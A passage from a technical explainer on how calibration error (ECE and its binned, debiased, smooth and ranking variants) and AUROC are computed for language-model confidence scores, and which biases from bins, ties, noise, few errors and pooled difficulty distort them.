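Equal-width bins can hold very different numbers of answers, since language models give most answers high scores. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of answers, so their edges depend on the scores. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) cites evidence that equal-mass bins give a less biased estimate than equal-width bins. She also describes a variant that uses the largest number of equal-mass bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

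Equal-mass bins suit continuous scores better than stated confidence. For example, 68% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers had a stated confidence of 100, so ten equal-mass bins would split identical scores across at least six bins. The order of the answers in the file might determine which bin each answer falls into, and the accuracies of these bins would differ only by chance.

Researchers can also combine the gaps in other ways. The root-mean-square calibration error is the square root of the weighted average of the squared gaps, so large gaps count for more. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, and is meant for applications where the worst case matters most.

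| Bins for the ten answers | ECE | Root-mean-square | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of equal width | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Ten of equal width, closed on the right | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Ten of equal width, closed on the left | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Five of equal mass | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

The maximum of 0.50 comes from answer 9 alone. On a small test, the largest gap often belongs to the bin with the fewest answers, so the maximum is useful only if every bin holds many answers.

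### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Binning can hide miscalibration. Suppose a bin from 0.8 to 1.0 contains 100 answers scored 0.82, of which 92 are right, and 100 answers scored 0.98, of which 88 are right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so the bin has no gap, even though every score in it is off by 0.10. With ten bins, the two groups would fall into different bins and ECE would be 0.10, but errors could still cancel within one of the narrower bins, for example between answers scored 0.91 and 0.99.

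*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives an example of a miscalibrated model whose binned error is zero. Cancellation within a bin can only lower ECE, because the absolute value of an average never exceeds the average of the absolute values. For the same reason, splitting a bin can raise ECE but never lower it. ECE is 0.34 when each of the ten answers has its own bin.

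However, that figure is no closer to the true calibration error. A bin with only one answer has an accuracy of either 0 or 1, so any confidence score in between produces a gap, however well calibrated the model is.

### The noise floor

The last example is an extreme case of a second distortion, which pushes ECE up. By chance, the accuracy in a bin is a little higher or lower than it would be over many more questions, and ECE counts a deviation in either direction as error, so even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero on almost any test.

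The size of this effect follows from basic statistics. Suppose a bin holds n answers, each of which has a probability p of being right, and the model gives them all a confidence of p. The observed accuracy then varies around p with a standard deviation of sqrt(p(1 − p)/n), and its distribution is approximately normal unless n is very small. A normally distributed quantity lies on average sqrt(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations from its mean. This gives

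expected gap ≈ sqrt(2p(1 − p)/(πn))

ECE is a weighted average of the gaps, so if p and n are similar across bins, its expected value is about the same as the expected gap in a single bin. This is the noise floor, the ECE expected from a perfectly calibrated model. The table assumes that every bin has an accuracy of 0.7 and the same number of predictions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Noise floor with 10 bins | Noise floor with 15 bins |
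|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.082 | 0.101 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 0.034 | 0.041 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.010 | 0.012 |

A perfectly calibrated model would typically get an ECE of 0.08 on GPQA Diamond, but the same ECE on MMLU-Pro would be clear evidence of miscalibration. Halving the ECE expected from a perfectly calibrated model takes four times as many questions or a quarter as many bins.

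The effect is even stronger for the ten answers. If each score were exactly the probability of being right, the average ECE with five bins would be 0.21, which is higher than the 0.15 observed. Such a model would get 7.5 answers right on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2, so this model's six correct answers are not unusual either.

Subtracting the floor from a measured ECE overcorrects, because noise adds less when the real gaps are larger. If a bin is truly overconfident by 0.20, chance increases its measured gap about as often as it reduces it, so the deviations mostly cancel. On GPQA Diamond, with ten bins and an accuracy of 0.7, true gaps of 0, 0.05 and 0.10 in every bin would produce an average ECE of about 0.08, 0.09 and 0.12. ECE would also vary by about 0.02 between sets of 198 questions, so one could not distinguish a perfectly calibrated model from one whose scores are all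 off by 0.05 from a single run.

### Accuracy and the number of bins

The noise floor depends on accuracy p, since p(1 − p) is largest at 0.5 and shrinks towards 0 and 1. With ten bins on GPQA Diamond, a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of 0.09 if its accuracy were 0.5 in every bin and 0.05 if it were 0.9, so the more accurate of two such models would look better calibrated.

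Minderer and colleagues derive the effect for squared gaps. In a bin with n answers, sampling adds on average

(variance of the labels + variance of the scores − 2 × covariance of scores and labels) ÷ n

to the squared gap. Higher accuracy reduces the variance of the labels once accuracy is above one half. More accurate models also tend to have scores that follow correctness more closely, which raises the covariance and reduces the bias further.

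They show that this can reverse a conclusion. After recalibrating each model in a family of image classifiers, they found a nearly straight-line relation between ECE and error rate, but the number of bins determined whether the more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated. They recommend judging models on accuracy and ECE together, because changing the bins rarely changed which models no other model beat on both measures. The same caution applies to claims that larger language models are better calibrated, since larger models are usually also more accurate.

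The number of bins thus involves a trade-off: few bins hide errors, while many bins add noise. Futami and Fujisawa derive a limit on the combined distortion for equal-width bins. With B bins and N answers, the expected distance between ECE and the true calibration error is at most

(1 + L)/B + sqrt(2B × log 2 / N)

where L limits how fast accuracy can change as confidence rises. The first term covers cancellation and the second covers noise. The sum is smallest when B grows in proportion to the cube root of N, so a test with eight times as many questions should have only twice as many bins. The distortion then shrinks with the cube root as well, so halving it takes eight times the data.

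The formula is a guide to how the number of bins should scale, but it is not enough to choose the number for a given test. With L = 1 and the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, about 52 bins would be best, but the limit is still 0.12, far above the noise floor. The usual 10 or 15 bins are defensible on a benchmark of this size. On GPQA Diamond, five bins would be better than 15.

### What an ECE of zero can hide

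Any model that uses its overall accuracy as the confidence score for every answer has an ECE of zero, even though a constant score can't separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The model in the first section that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is an example. Its ECE is zero for any number of equal-width bins, because all the answers fall in one bin. The true calibration error is also zero, so this is a limit of calibration itself, and a better estimator would not help.

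On small tests, noise can even give such a model a lower ECE than a well-calibrated one. On GPQA Diamond, all 198 of its answers would fall into one bin, where the expected ECE from noise is only 0.03. A perfectly calibrated model with the same overall accuracy, but with answers spread evenly over ten bins with accuracies from 0.35 to 0.96, would have an expected ECE of about 0.07. The model with useless scores would therefore usually have the lower ECE.

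Pooling different kinds of questions can also hide errors. Suppose a model assigns 0.75 confidence to every answer and gets 90% of the history questions and 60% of the mathematics questions right. If the test has equal numbers of both, ECE is zero. Computed separately, ECE is 0.15 for each subject, because the model is underconfident in history and overconfident in mathematics. The scores are calibrated for the mixture but too high for a user who asks only about mathematics. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* avoids this cancellation by computing ECE for each held-out part of its data before averaging. Lane describes a diagram that shows the cancellation by dividing each bin into the two groups whose accuracies differ most.

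Splitting a benchmark into subjects brings the noise back, however. MMLU has about 246 questions per subject, so with ten bins the noise floor for each subject is about 0.07. Averaging over the 57 subjects does not reduce it, because noise inflates all 57 values. Mean confidence minus accuracy in each subject, which Hendrycks and colleagues examined for GPT-3, is simpler and more reliable here. It amounts to using a single bin and has a noise floor of about 0.02. Reporting each difference with its sign keeps opposite errors from cancelling.

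### Small shifts and large jumps

ECE can change abruptly when confidence scores barely change. Suppose a model assigns 0.501 to 500 right answers and 0.499 to 500 wrong ones. With a bin edge at 0.5, the two groups fall into different bins and ECE is 0.499. If every score shifted by 0.001 to exactly 0.5, all the answers would share a bin with an accuracy of 0.5, and ECE would be zero.

The true calibration error makes the same jump, so different bins would not solve this. If answers scored 0.501 are always right, their scores are off by 0.499. Yet a user acting on these scores would treat all 1,000 answers as about 50% likely to be right in either case. Harmless changes such as rounding the scores to two decimals can therefore alter ECE substantially, at least in contrived cases like this one. For ordinary models the effect is usually smaller and comes mostly from groups of answers that cross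 a bin edge.

### Correcting for noise

Kumar and colleagues propose a debiased estimator, which subtracts an estimate of the sampling noise from each squared gap:

debiased squared gap = (mean confidence − accuracy)² − accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ (n − 1)

The weighted average of these values estimates the squared calibration error. The number of answers required grows with the square root of the number of bins, rather than with the number of bins as it does for the ordinary estimator. With 16 bins, this means roughly a quarter as many answers are required.

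Splitting the ten answers into two bins of five gives an uncorrected squared error of 0.024. The upper bin has a squared gap of 0.012 and a correction of 0.040, and the lower bin has a squared gap of 0.036 and a correction of 0.060. Subtracting each correction from its squared gap and averaging the two results gives a debiased estimate of −0.026. The true squared error can't be negative, but the estimate can be when the gaps are smaller than chance alone would be expected to produce, as they are here.

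The correction applies to squared gaps, so the result is not comparable with an ordinary ECE. It also requires at least two answers in every bin and does not correct for errors that cancel inside a bin. Kumar and colleagues prove their result for models whose scores take a single value in each bin, where such cancellation cannot occur.

### Replacing the bins

Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced in 2024, has no bins. At each confidence level, it averages the differences between label and score over nearby answers, giving closer answers more weight. The method sets the width of this neighbourhood automatically (Berta, Braun and colleagues, *V-ECE*, 2026). A small shift in a score then causes only a small change in the result.

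Smooth ECE is closely tied to the distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change to the scores that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the example with scores of 0.499 and 0.501, moving every score to 0.5 is enough, so the distance is at most 0.001. This matches the intuition that these scores are nearly harmless to someone who reads them as probabilities. However, a small distance does not guarantee a small calibration error in the original sense, and the values cannot be compared with published ECE figures.

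V-ECE keeps the true calibration error as its target. It relies on a recalibration function, which takes a confidence score and predicts how often answers with that score are right. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the answers into five parts.
2. Fit the recalibration function on four of them.
3. For each answer in the remaining part, check whether the function puts the accuracy above or below the model's score. If above, record label minus score, and if below, record score minus label.
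4. Repeat this for each part and average all the recorded values.

Suppose answers scored 0.90 are right 80% of the time, and the recalibration function correctly predicts an accuracy below 0.90. Each right answer contributes 0.90 − 1 = −0.10 and each wrong one contributes 0.90, so the average is 0.8 × (−0.10) + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.10, which is the true gap. A prediction of 0.60 or 0.85 would give the same result, because V-ECE only uses whether the prediction is above or below the score. If the function wrongly predicted an accuracy above 0.90, the average would be −0.10. Such mistakes can only lower the expected result, so V-ECE is on average no higher than the true calibration error.

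Berta and colleagues tested this on 176 two-class classifiers for tabular data. Nobody knows the true calibration error of a real classifier, so they fitted another model to the relation between scores and outcomes and drew new labels from its predictions, for which the true error is known. Most estimators that fit and evaluate on the same answers, including binned ECE, overestimated the true error in 69% to 98% of runs, while the versions of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%. The default version of V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the true error.

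The results are less decisive about ordinary ECE than the overall ranking of methods suggests. On absolute gaps, V-ECE was statistically tied with plain ECE over 15 equal-mass bins. Methods that fit and evaluate on the same answers were better at ranking the eight models for each dataset. Many of the classifiers were also well calibrated, with a median true calibration error of 0.012, whereas language models often have much larger errors. Equal-mass ECE remains a reasonable choice for comparing models on one large benchmark. V-ECE is more useful for cautiously estimating the size of the error, and fitting it takes under two seconds per 1,000 answers on a laptop.

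### Comparing neighbours

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) introduces rankECE, an estimate of calibration error that needs neither bins nor a fitted function. The method sorts the answers by confidence, subtracts each answer's confidence from its label, multiplies each difference by the next answer's difference, and divides the sum of these products by the number of answers.

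The method works because neighbours have almost the same score but independent labels. If answers scored 0.90 are right 80% of the time, label minus score averages −0.10 for each neighbour, and the product of the two differences averages 0.01, the square of the gap. Chance deviations in the two labels are independent, so their product averages zero. The expected value of rankECE lies between zero and the squared calibration error, although a single sample can give a negative value.

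The ten answers also show a problem with ties. Answers 3 and 4 both have a score of 0.90, but one is right and the other is wrong. The result is −0.05 or −0.06, depending on which comes first. The basic method assumes that no two scores are equal, so stated confidence requires the extended version that Chatterjee and Barber give for ties.

In experiments with simulated data and with product and restaurant reviews, rankECE came closer to the squared calibration error than binned estimates did. It can still be far too low if the gap between confidence and accuracy fluctuates rapidly as confidence rises, but such fluctuation is unlikely for most models. The theoretical bound on its sampling error also needs a great deal of data to be useful. With 12,032 answers, the estimate is guaranteed to fall within 0.028 of its expected value 95% of the time, but a model whose confidence is off by 0.10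 everywhere has a squared calibration error of only 0.01. The actual sampling error is probably much smaller than this bound.

### Why no estimator works for every model

Chatterjee and Barber also state that no method can estimate the squared calibration error accurately in every case. Suppose a model can produce every score in some range around a value c. Then for any estimation method and any test size, there is some pattern of right and wrong answers for which the method is off by at least c(1 − c)/2 on average. For c = 0.5, this is 0.125.

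Two hypothetical cases show why. In both, a model's scores are all different and very close to 0.5. In the first, every answer has an even chance of being right, so the squared calibration error is practically zero. In the second, the range of scores is divided into extremely narrow strips, and the answers in each strip are either all right or all wrong, with no discernible pattern from strip to strip. Every score is then off by about 0.5, so the squared calibration error is about 0.25. If the strips are so narrow that no two test answers share one, the right and wrong answers look like coin flips in both cases. Any method of estimating the squared error therefore gives the same result on average in both, and that average must be off by at least 0.125 in one of them.

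This means that no estimator is uniformly consistent, which would require its error to shrink at a guaranteed rate for all models at once. For any single model, rankECE converges to the squared calibration error as the number of answers grows, but we can't know in advance how many answers are enough without an assumption, such as a limit on how fast accuracy changes with confidence. Such assumptions are plausible for language models, since accuracy is unlikely to differ much between confidences of 0.812 and 0.813.

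Berta and colleagues prove a related limit for a simple model that gives every answer a score of 0.5. Its calibration error is the distance between its accuracy and 0.5. They show that the average result of any estimator, plotted against accuracy, is a smooth polynomial curve. The true calibration error has a sharp corner at an accuracy of 0.5, so the two curves can't match everywhere, and every estimator of ECE is biased at some accuracies.

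When models state their confidence, they use so few different values that each can have its own bin. Overconfidence at one value then cannot cancel underconfidence at another, so sampling noise is the only remaining distortion. The same applies when confidence is measured by agreement among ten sampled answers.

### What to report

A reader can only interpret an ECE if the paper states the number of bins, whether they have equal width or equal mass, and which edge each bin includes. The reader also needs the number of answers used, which can be well below the size of the benchmark if the researchers dropped unreadable replies. It is even better to publish the score and label of every answer, so that others can recompute ECE with their own bins.

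The ECE estimate also needs an interval, and Lane describes two ways to obtain one by simulation. The first, bootstrapping, draws many new samples of the same size from the original answers, with replacement, and computes ECE for each. It works poorly for a nearly calibrated model because resampling adds to the noise already in the data. For a perfectly calibrated model on GPQA Diamond, the true ECE is zero, but the average computed ECE would be about 0.08 on the original answers and about 0.12 on the bootstrapped samples.

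Consistency resampling draws new scores in the same way but also generates new labels from an assumed relation between confidence and accuracy. If the assumption is perfect calibration, an answer scored 0.80 gets the label 1 with probability 0.80. The resulting ECE values show the range that noise alone would produce with the model's actual scores. This method therefore doesn't need the noise-floor table's assumption that accuracy is the same in every bin.

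A complete result might read: "ECE was 0.09 with ten equal-mass bins on 198 questions; a perfectly calibrated model with the same scores would get between 0.04 and 0.12 in 95% of simulations." Because 0.09 falls within that range, the test found no evidence of miscalibration, though an ECE of 0.09 reported alone would have suggested some.

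## AUROC: how it is computed and what distorts it

AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, has no bins and depends only on the order of the scores. This avoids most of the problems of ECE but introduces several others.

### Counting pairs

To compute AUROC, pair every right answer with every wrong one. A pair counts 1 if the right answer has the higher score, one half if the scores are equal, and 0 if the wrong answer has the higher score. AUROC is the average over all pairs:

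AUROC = (pairs where the right answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (right answers × wrong answers)

The ten invented answers include six right and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs.

| Wrong answer | Score | Right answers scored higher | Tied | Right answers scored lower | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.90 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
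| 10 | 0.35 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Sum | | 19 | 1 | 4 | 19.5 |

AUROC is 19.5 ÷ 24, or 0.81. Random scores would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to score higher than correct ones. Answer 4, identified earlier as the error a reviewer would miss, accounts for 3.5 of the 4.5 lost points.

### The curve behind the name

AUROC is also the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. If a system accepts every answer whose score reaches a threshold, the true-positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. "Positive" here means a correct answer, as in the formulas of *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026). Lowering the threshold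 raises both rates from 0 to 1, which traces the curve.

| Accept scores of at least | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2/6 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 3/6 | 1/4 |
| 0.85 | 4/6 | 1/4 |
| 0.75 | 5/6 | 1/4 |
| 0.70 | 5/6 | 2/4 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 2/4 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 1 |

The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, starting at (0, 0). Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.8125 under the curve, the same value as counting pairs. Most steps are vertical or horizontal, but the step to a threshold of 0.90 is diagonal because it admits answers 3 and 4 together. The triangle under a diagonal has half the area of the full rectangle, so a tie gets half credit.

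ROC curves with different shapes can have the same area, so a plot of the curve can show differences that AUROC does not. Suppose a model gives 800 right and 200 wrong answers. One confidence score ranks 100 of the wrong answers below all other answers and orders the remaining 900 at random. Another ranks 400 of the right answers above all other answers and orders the remaining 600 at random. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. A reviewer who wants to find errors quickly would do better with the first score, because the 100 lowest-ranked answers are all wrong. The second is better for selecting error-free answers, since its top 400 are all right.

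### Ranks instead of scores

Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged because it preserves their order. For example, squaring the ten scores lowers mean confidence from 0.75 to 0.60, which equals the accuracy, but AUROC remains 0.81. Rounding can change AUROC because it can make two different scores equal.

A computer can therefore rank the scores instead of comparing every pair. In the example, the lowest score gets rank 1, and tied scores share the average of their ranks. The ranks of the six right answers add up to 40.5. Subtracting 21, the smallest possible sum of six ranks, gives 19.5 again. This number is the Mann-Whitney U statistic, and *Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics*, a paper on predicting where species live, describes its equivalence to the area under the curve.

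The Mann-Whitney test, also known as the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, checks whether U is larger than chance would explain. Of the 210 ways to choose which four of the ten answers are wrong, 13 give a U of at least 19.5. Scores unrelated to correctness would do this well about 6% of the time, so these ten answers are weak evidence that the model tends to score its correct answers above its wrong ones.

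To illustrate the size of an AUROC, Li and Steyvers (2025) assume in *Beyond Accuracy* that the scores of right and wrong answers, converted to log-odds, follow two normal distributions with the same standard deviation. AUROC then depends only on the distance between their means. It is 0.64 when the means are half a standard deviation apart, 0.76 for one and 0.92 for two. Even at 0.76, the distributions overlap heavily.

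### Another AUROC with the same name

Machine-learning papers often report an AUROC that has little to do with confidence in an answer. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) computes an AUROC for each of six diagnoses by testing whether texts with that diagnosis get a higher probability for it than other texts do, and averages the six. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the same method would test whether the letter A gets a higher probability on questions where A is the correct answer than on other questions.

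The AUROC for each letter and the AUROC for correctness can differ greatly. Suppose a model is right on 90% of four-option questions, always gives its chosen letter a probability of 0.95 and splits the rest equally among the other three. If the correct answers and the model's errors are spread evenly over the letters, the AUROC for each letter is 0.93, because the model usually chooses the correct option. But the AUROC for correctness is 0.5, because right and wrong answers have the same confidence.

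Li and Steyvers warn against confusing the two, and *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) uses the name "correctness AUROC" to distinguish them. Psychologists call correctness AUROC the type 2 AUROC because the answer is the first judgment and the confidence in it is the second. A reported AUROC is ambiguous unless the paper defines what counts as positive.

### Ties

Ties matter most for stated confidence because models use few distinct values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and to state its confidence. The model used only eight different values, and more than half of its responses gave exactly 95%.

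With so many ties, their treatment can dominate the result. Suppose a model uses only two values on 1,000 questions.

| Stated confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 700 | 140 |
| 80 | 100 | 60 |

The right answer has the higher score in 42,000 of the 160,000 pairs and the lower score in 14,000. The other 104,000 pairs are ties.

| Treatment of ties | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Half credit | 0.59 |
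| No credit | 0.26 |
| Order in the file, with all right answers listed first | 0.91 |

Half credit for ties is correct because a system choosing between two answers with equal scores can only choose at random. It is also the standard definition, as given for predictions about genetic variants in *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects*. The formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) counts only pairs in which the right answer scores strictly higher. Implementing it literally would give the result in the second row, although the formula may be shorthand for what standard software computes.

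*Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* compared ten programs and found that most produce identical AUROCs. One of the ten, PerfMeas, breaks ties by input order when it draws the precision-recall curve. Breaking ties this way for AUROC would give the third row if the file were sorted by correctness. Shuffling the order of the answers and recomputing AUROC is a simple check, since a correct program will return the same value.

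Even with correct treatment, ties limit what an AUROC can show. When a score takes only two values,

AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of wrong answers with the low score − share of right answers with the low score)

The model in the example gives the low score to 30% of its wrong answers and 12.5% of its right ones, which yields an AUROC of 0.59. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.68 for small models that stated maximum confidence in 87% to 97% of their responses. The ranking came almost entirely from the few remaining responses, because the scores could not order the answers tied at the maximum.

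Merdjanovska and colleagues tried to break the ties by averaging over all the digits the model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities. This produced at least 630 different values per dataset instead of 12 or fewer. Across four datasets, AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so breaking the ties added little useful information. Their choice of how to join the points moved one method from first place to last on a related measure, the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of rejected answers.

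### Few errors

AUROC has no noise floor, since its average over many small tests equals the true value. But the result of a single small test can be far off. Its precision depends mostly on the number of correct or wrong answers, whichever is smaller, and accurate models have fewer wrong answers.

A formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982 estimates the standard error. With R right answers, W wrong answers and an AUROC of A,

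standard error = sqrt{[A(1 − A) + (R − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (W − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (R × W)}

where Q₁ = A ÷ (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² ÷ (1 + A). Q₁ estimates the probability that two randomly chosen right answers both score higher than one wrong answer, and Q₂ the probability that one right answer scores higher than two wrong ones.

A model with 90% accuracy on GPQA Diamond gets 178 questions right and 20 wrong. If its AUROC is 0.80, the standard error is 0.042, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.88. But the expressions for Q₁ and Q₂ assume particular shapes for the two score distributions. Treating wrong answers as the positives, with low confidence as their signal, leaves AUROC unchanged but raises the standard error to 0.061. The table shows both versions for an AUROC of 0.80 on the 198 questions.

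| Accuracy | Wrong answers | Standard error, right answers as positives | Standard error, wrong answers as positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 79 | 0.031 | 0.034 |
| 90% | 20 | 0.042 | 0.061 |
| 95% | 10 | 0.055 | 0.085 |
| 98% | 4 | 0.084 | 0.134 |

A benchmark therefore becomes less informative about ranking as models improve. On MMLU-Pro, a model with 90% accuracy still makes about 1,200 errors, so the first version of the formula gives a standard error of only 0.005.

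AUROC is undefined when a model makes no errors, because there are no pairs of correct and incorrect answers to compare. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) gave models invented case descriptions and had them choose between Alzheimer-type decline and cognitive problems due to depression. Each model answered 108 questions with a definite correct answer. GPT-5.5 got all of them right, so it had no AUROC, although its confidence varied with the strength of the evidence.

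The other results show that AUROC is fragile just below that point. GPT-5 scored 0.919 and GPT-4.1-mini 0.786, but judging by their accuracies, they made only six and four errors, respectively. The formula gives a standard error of about 0.09 for GPT-4.1-mini, and even that understates the uncertainty because the 108 questions were 36 cases, each worded three ways. Nazzal concludes that newer or stronger models do not necessarily have more informative confidence. That may be true, but there are too few errors to rank the accurate models.

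*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* reports AUROC as not estimable when a model gives fewer than five right answers or fewer than five wrong ones, which excluded GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on one set of exam questions. That minimum is low, given the standard errors in the table.

Bootstrapping avoids the formula's assumptions about shape, but it also needs enough errors. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) drew 2,000 bootstrap samples for each model and dataset, including ARC-Challenge, and discarded any in which all answers were right or all were wrong. With four errors among 198 answers, about 2% of samples contain no error. With one error, 37% contain none, and in the rest every error is a copy of the same wrong answer, so the interval doesn't account for how other errors would have scored.

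### Easy and hard questions in one pool

Most pairs on a benchmark combine answers to different questions, often from different subjects. A confidence score can rank these pairs well just because it is lower for hard subjects. Suppose a test has 1,000 history and 1,000 mathematics questions, and model D gives the same confidence to every answer in a subject.

| Subject | Confidence | Right | Wrong | AUROC within the subject |
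|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.90 | 900 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Mathematics | 0.50 | 500 | 500 | 0.50 |
| Both together | | 1,400 | 600 | 0.74 (pooled) |

Within each subject, model D assigns the same confidence to right and wrong answers, so all 340,000 within-subject pairs are ties. But the pool also contains 450,000 pairs of a right history answer and a wrong mathematics answer, and the right answer has higher confidence in all of them. The wrong answer has higher confidence only in the 50,000 pairs of a right mathematics answer and a wrong history answer.

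*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) writes the pooled value as a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within groups + (1 − λ) × AUROC between groups

where λ is the share of pairs that come from the same group. For model D, λ is 0.40, the value within subjects is 0.50 and the value between them is 0.90, which gives 0.74.

Pooling can even reverse a comparison between models. Suppose model E has the same accuracies as model D but, in both subjects, gives a high score to 65% of its right answers and 35% of its wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.65 in each subject and overall. Model D has a higher pooled AUROC than model E but a lower AUROC in both subjects. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) relates this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within the groups, and does not use pooled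 AUROC as a headline result.

The pooled AUROC can be useful to a reviewer who receives history and mathematics answers in the same proportions as the test, because it helps to know that the mathematics answers need more checking. But model D's scores don't help a user who asks only about mathematics. The relevant number for this user is the AUROC within mathematics, or an average over subjects that counts only pairs of answers from the same subject. Averaging works better for AUROC than for ECE, because the noise in the per-subject values has no upward bias and mostly cancels.

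Difficulty also varies between questions within a subject. To isolate its effect, researchers have a model attempt each question several times and compare right and wrong attempts at the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) did this for scores based on token probabilities. One of them, the gap between the two highest logits, had a pooled AUROC of 0.799 but only 0.583 for pairs from the same question. About 99% of all pairs came from different questions, so the weak result within questions hardly affected the pooled AUROC. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) found a more extreme case in agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. A predictor based only on the difficulty of each task had an AUROC of 0.945 pooled and exactly 0.5 within tasks.

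Multiple-choice evaluations usually record one answer per question, so AUROC doesn't compare two answers to the same question. As *It's the Problem, Not the Path* points out, question difficulty alone could then produce any AUROC, however high. Such a test can't show whether the score reflects anything about the particular answer or only about the question.

There is some evidence that stated confidence predicts correctness beyond what question difficulty explains. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared only attempts at questions with the same estimated difficulty and still found an average AUROC of 0.74 for stated confidence over nine benchmarks and four models. This control is weaker than comparing attempts at the same question, because two questions with the same estimate can still differ in difficulty.

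### Each model is scored on its own errors

When two models take the same test, they get different questions wrong, so their AUROCs measure performance on different sorting tasks. Suppose an improved version of the model behind the ten answers gets answers 9 and 10 right, with a confidence of 0.95 for each, and leaves the other eight unchanged. Accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.80. AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.72, even though no confidence score has become worse, because the two remaining errors, answers 4 and 7, are the ones that were hardest to detect.

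Conversely, AUROC rises when a model makes more careless errors. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, had three models answer open-ended factual questions at different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. Between the lowest and highest temperature, AUROC rose by 0.07 to 0.15 in all six combinations of model and dataset, while accuracy fell. This is probably partly because high temperatures make a model write improbable tokens, which produce errors with low scores.

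Comparing two confidence scores for the same answers avoids this problem, because both scores are tested on the same errors and correct answers. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) compares stated confidence with token probabilities this way. Comparing two models requires correcting for their difference in skill, if that is possible.

### Correcting for skill

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, explains how skill at a task affects AUROC. For a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative, the theory assumes that each review produces some amount of internal evidence, measured on a single scale. The evidence follows one normal curve for negative reviews and another for positive reviews, each with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the centres of the curves is called d′ ("d-prime"). The larger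 d′ is, the fewer errors someone makes by answering "positive" whenever the evidence is above the midpoint between the centres.

The best available confidence score is the distance of the evidence from the midpoint. Its AUROC follows from d′ alone:

| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC with the best possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

A model with 84% accuracy can thus reach an AUROC of at most 0.80 in this setting, but the same score would be poor for a model with 93% accuracy. Better evidence improves both the answers and the confidence in them. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* notes that measures not corrected for performance can therefore make people's insight into their own judgments seem related across tasks when only their performance is related.

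Meta-d′ measures the confidence ratings on the same scale as d′, as the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce them. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio, the share of the available information that the confidence ratings reflect. For example, a model with a d′ of 3 and an AUROC of 0.80 has a meta-d′ of 2 and an M-ratio of 0.67.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) measured M-ratios for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on three tasks with two possible answers: whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. Each model completed at least 10,000 trials per task. M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model left some information unused when rating its confidence.

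AUROC followed d′ across the nine combinations of model and task, with a rank correlation of 0.9. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed between tasks but the M-ratio did not, which suggests that the differences in AUROC came from skill at the task. Mistral on speech and writing even had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek on positive and negative sentences. However, the two measures mostly agreed in comparisons between models on the same task. AUROC is therefore a reasonable way to compare models of similar accuracy on one benchmark, but a poor way to compare results across benchmarks.

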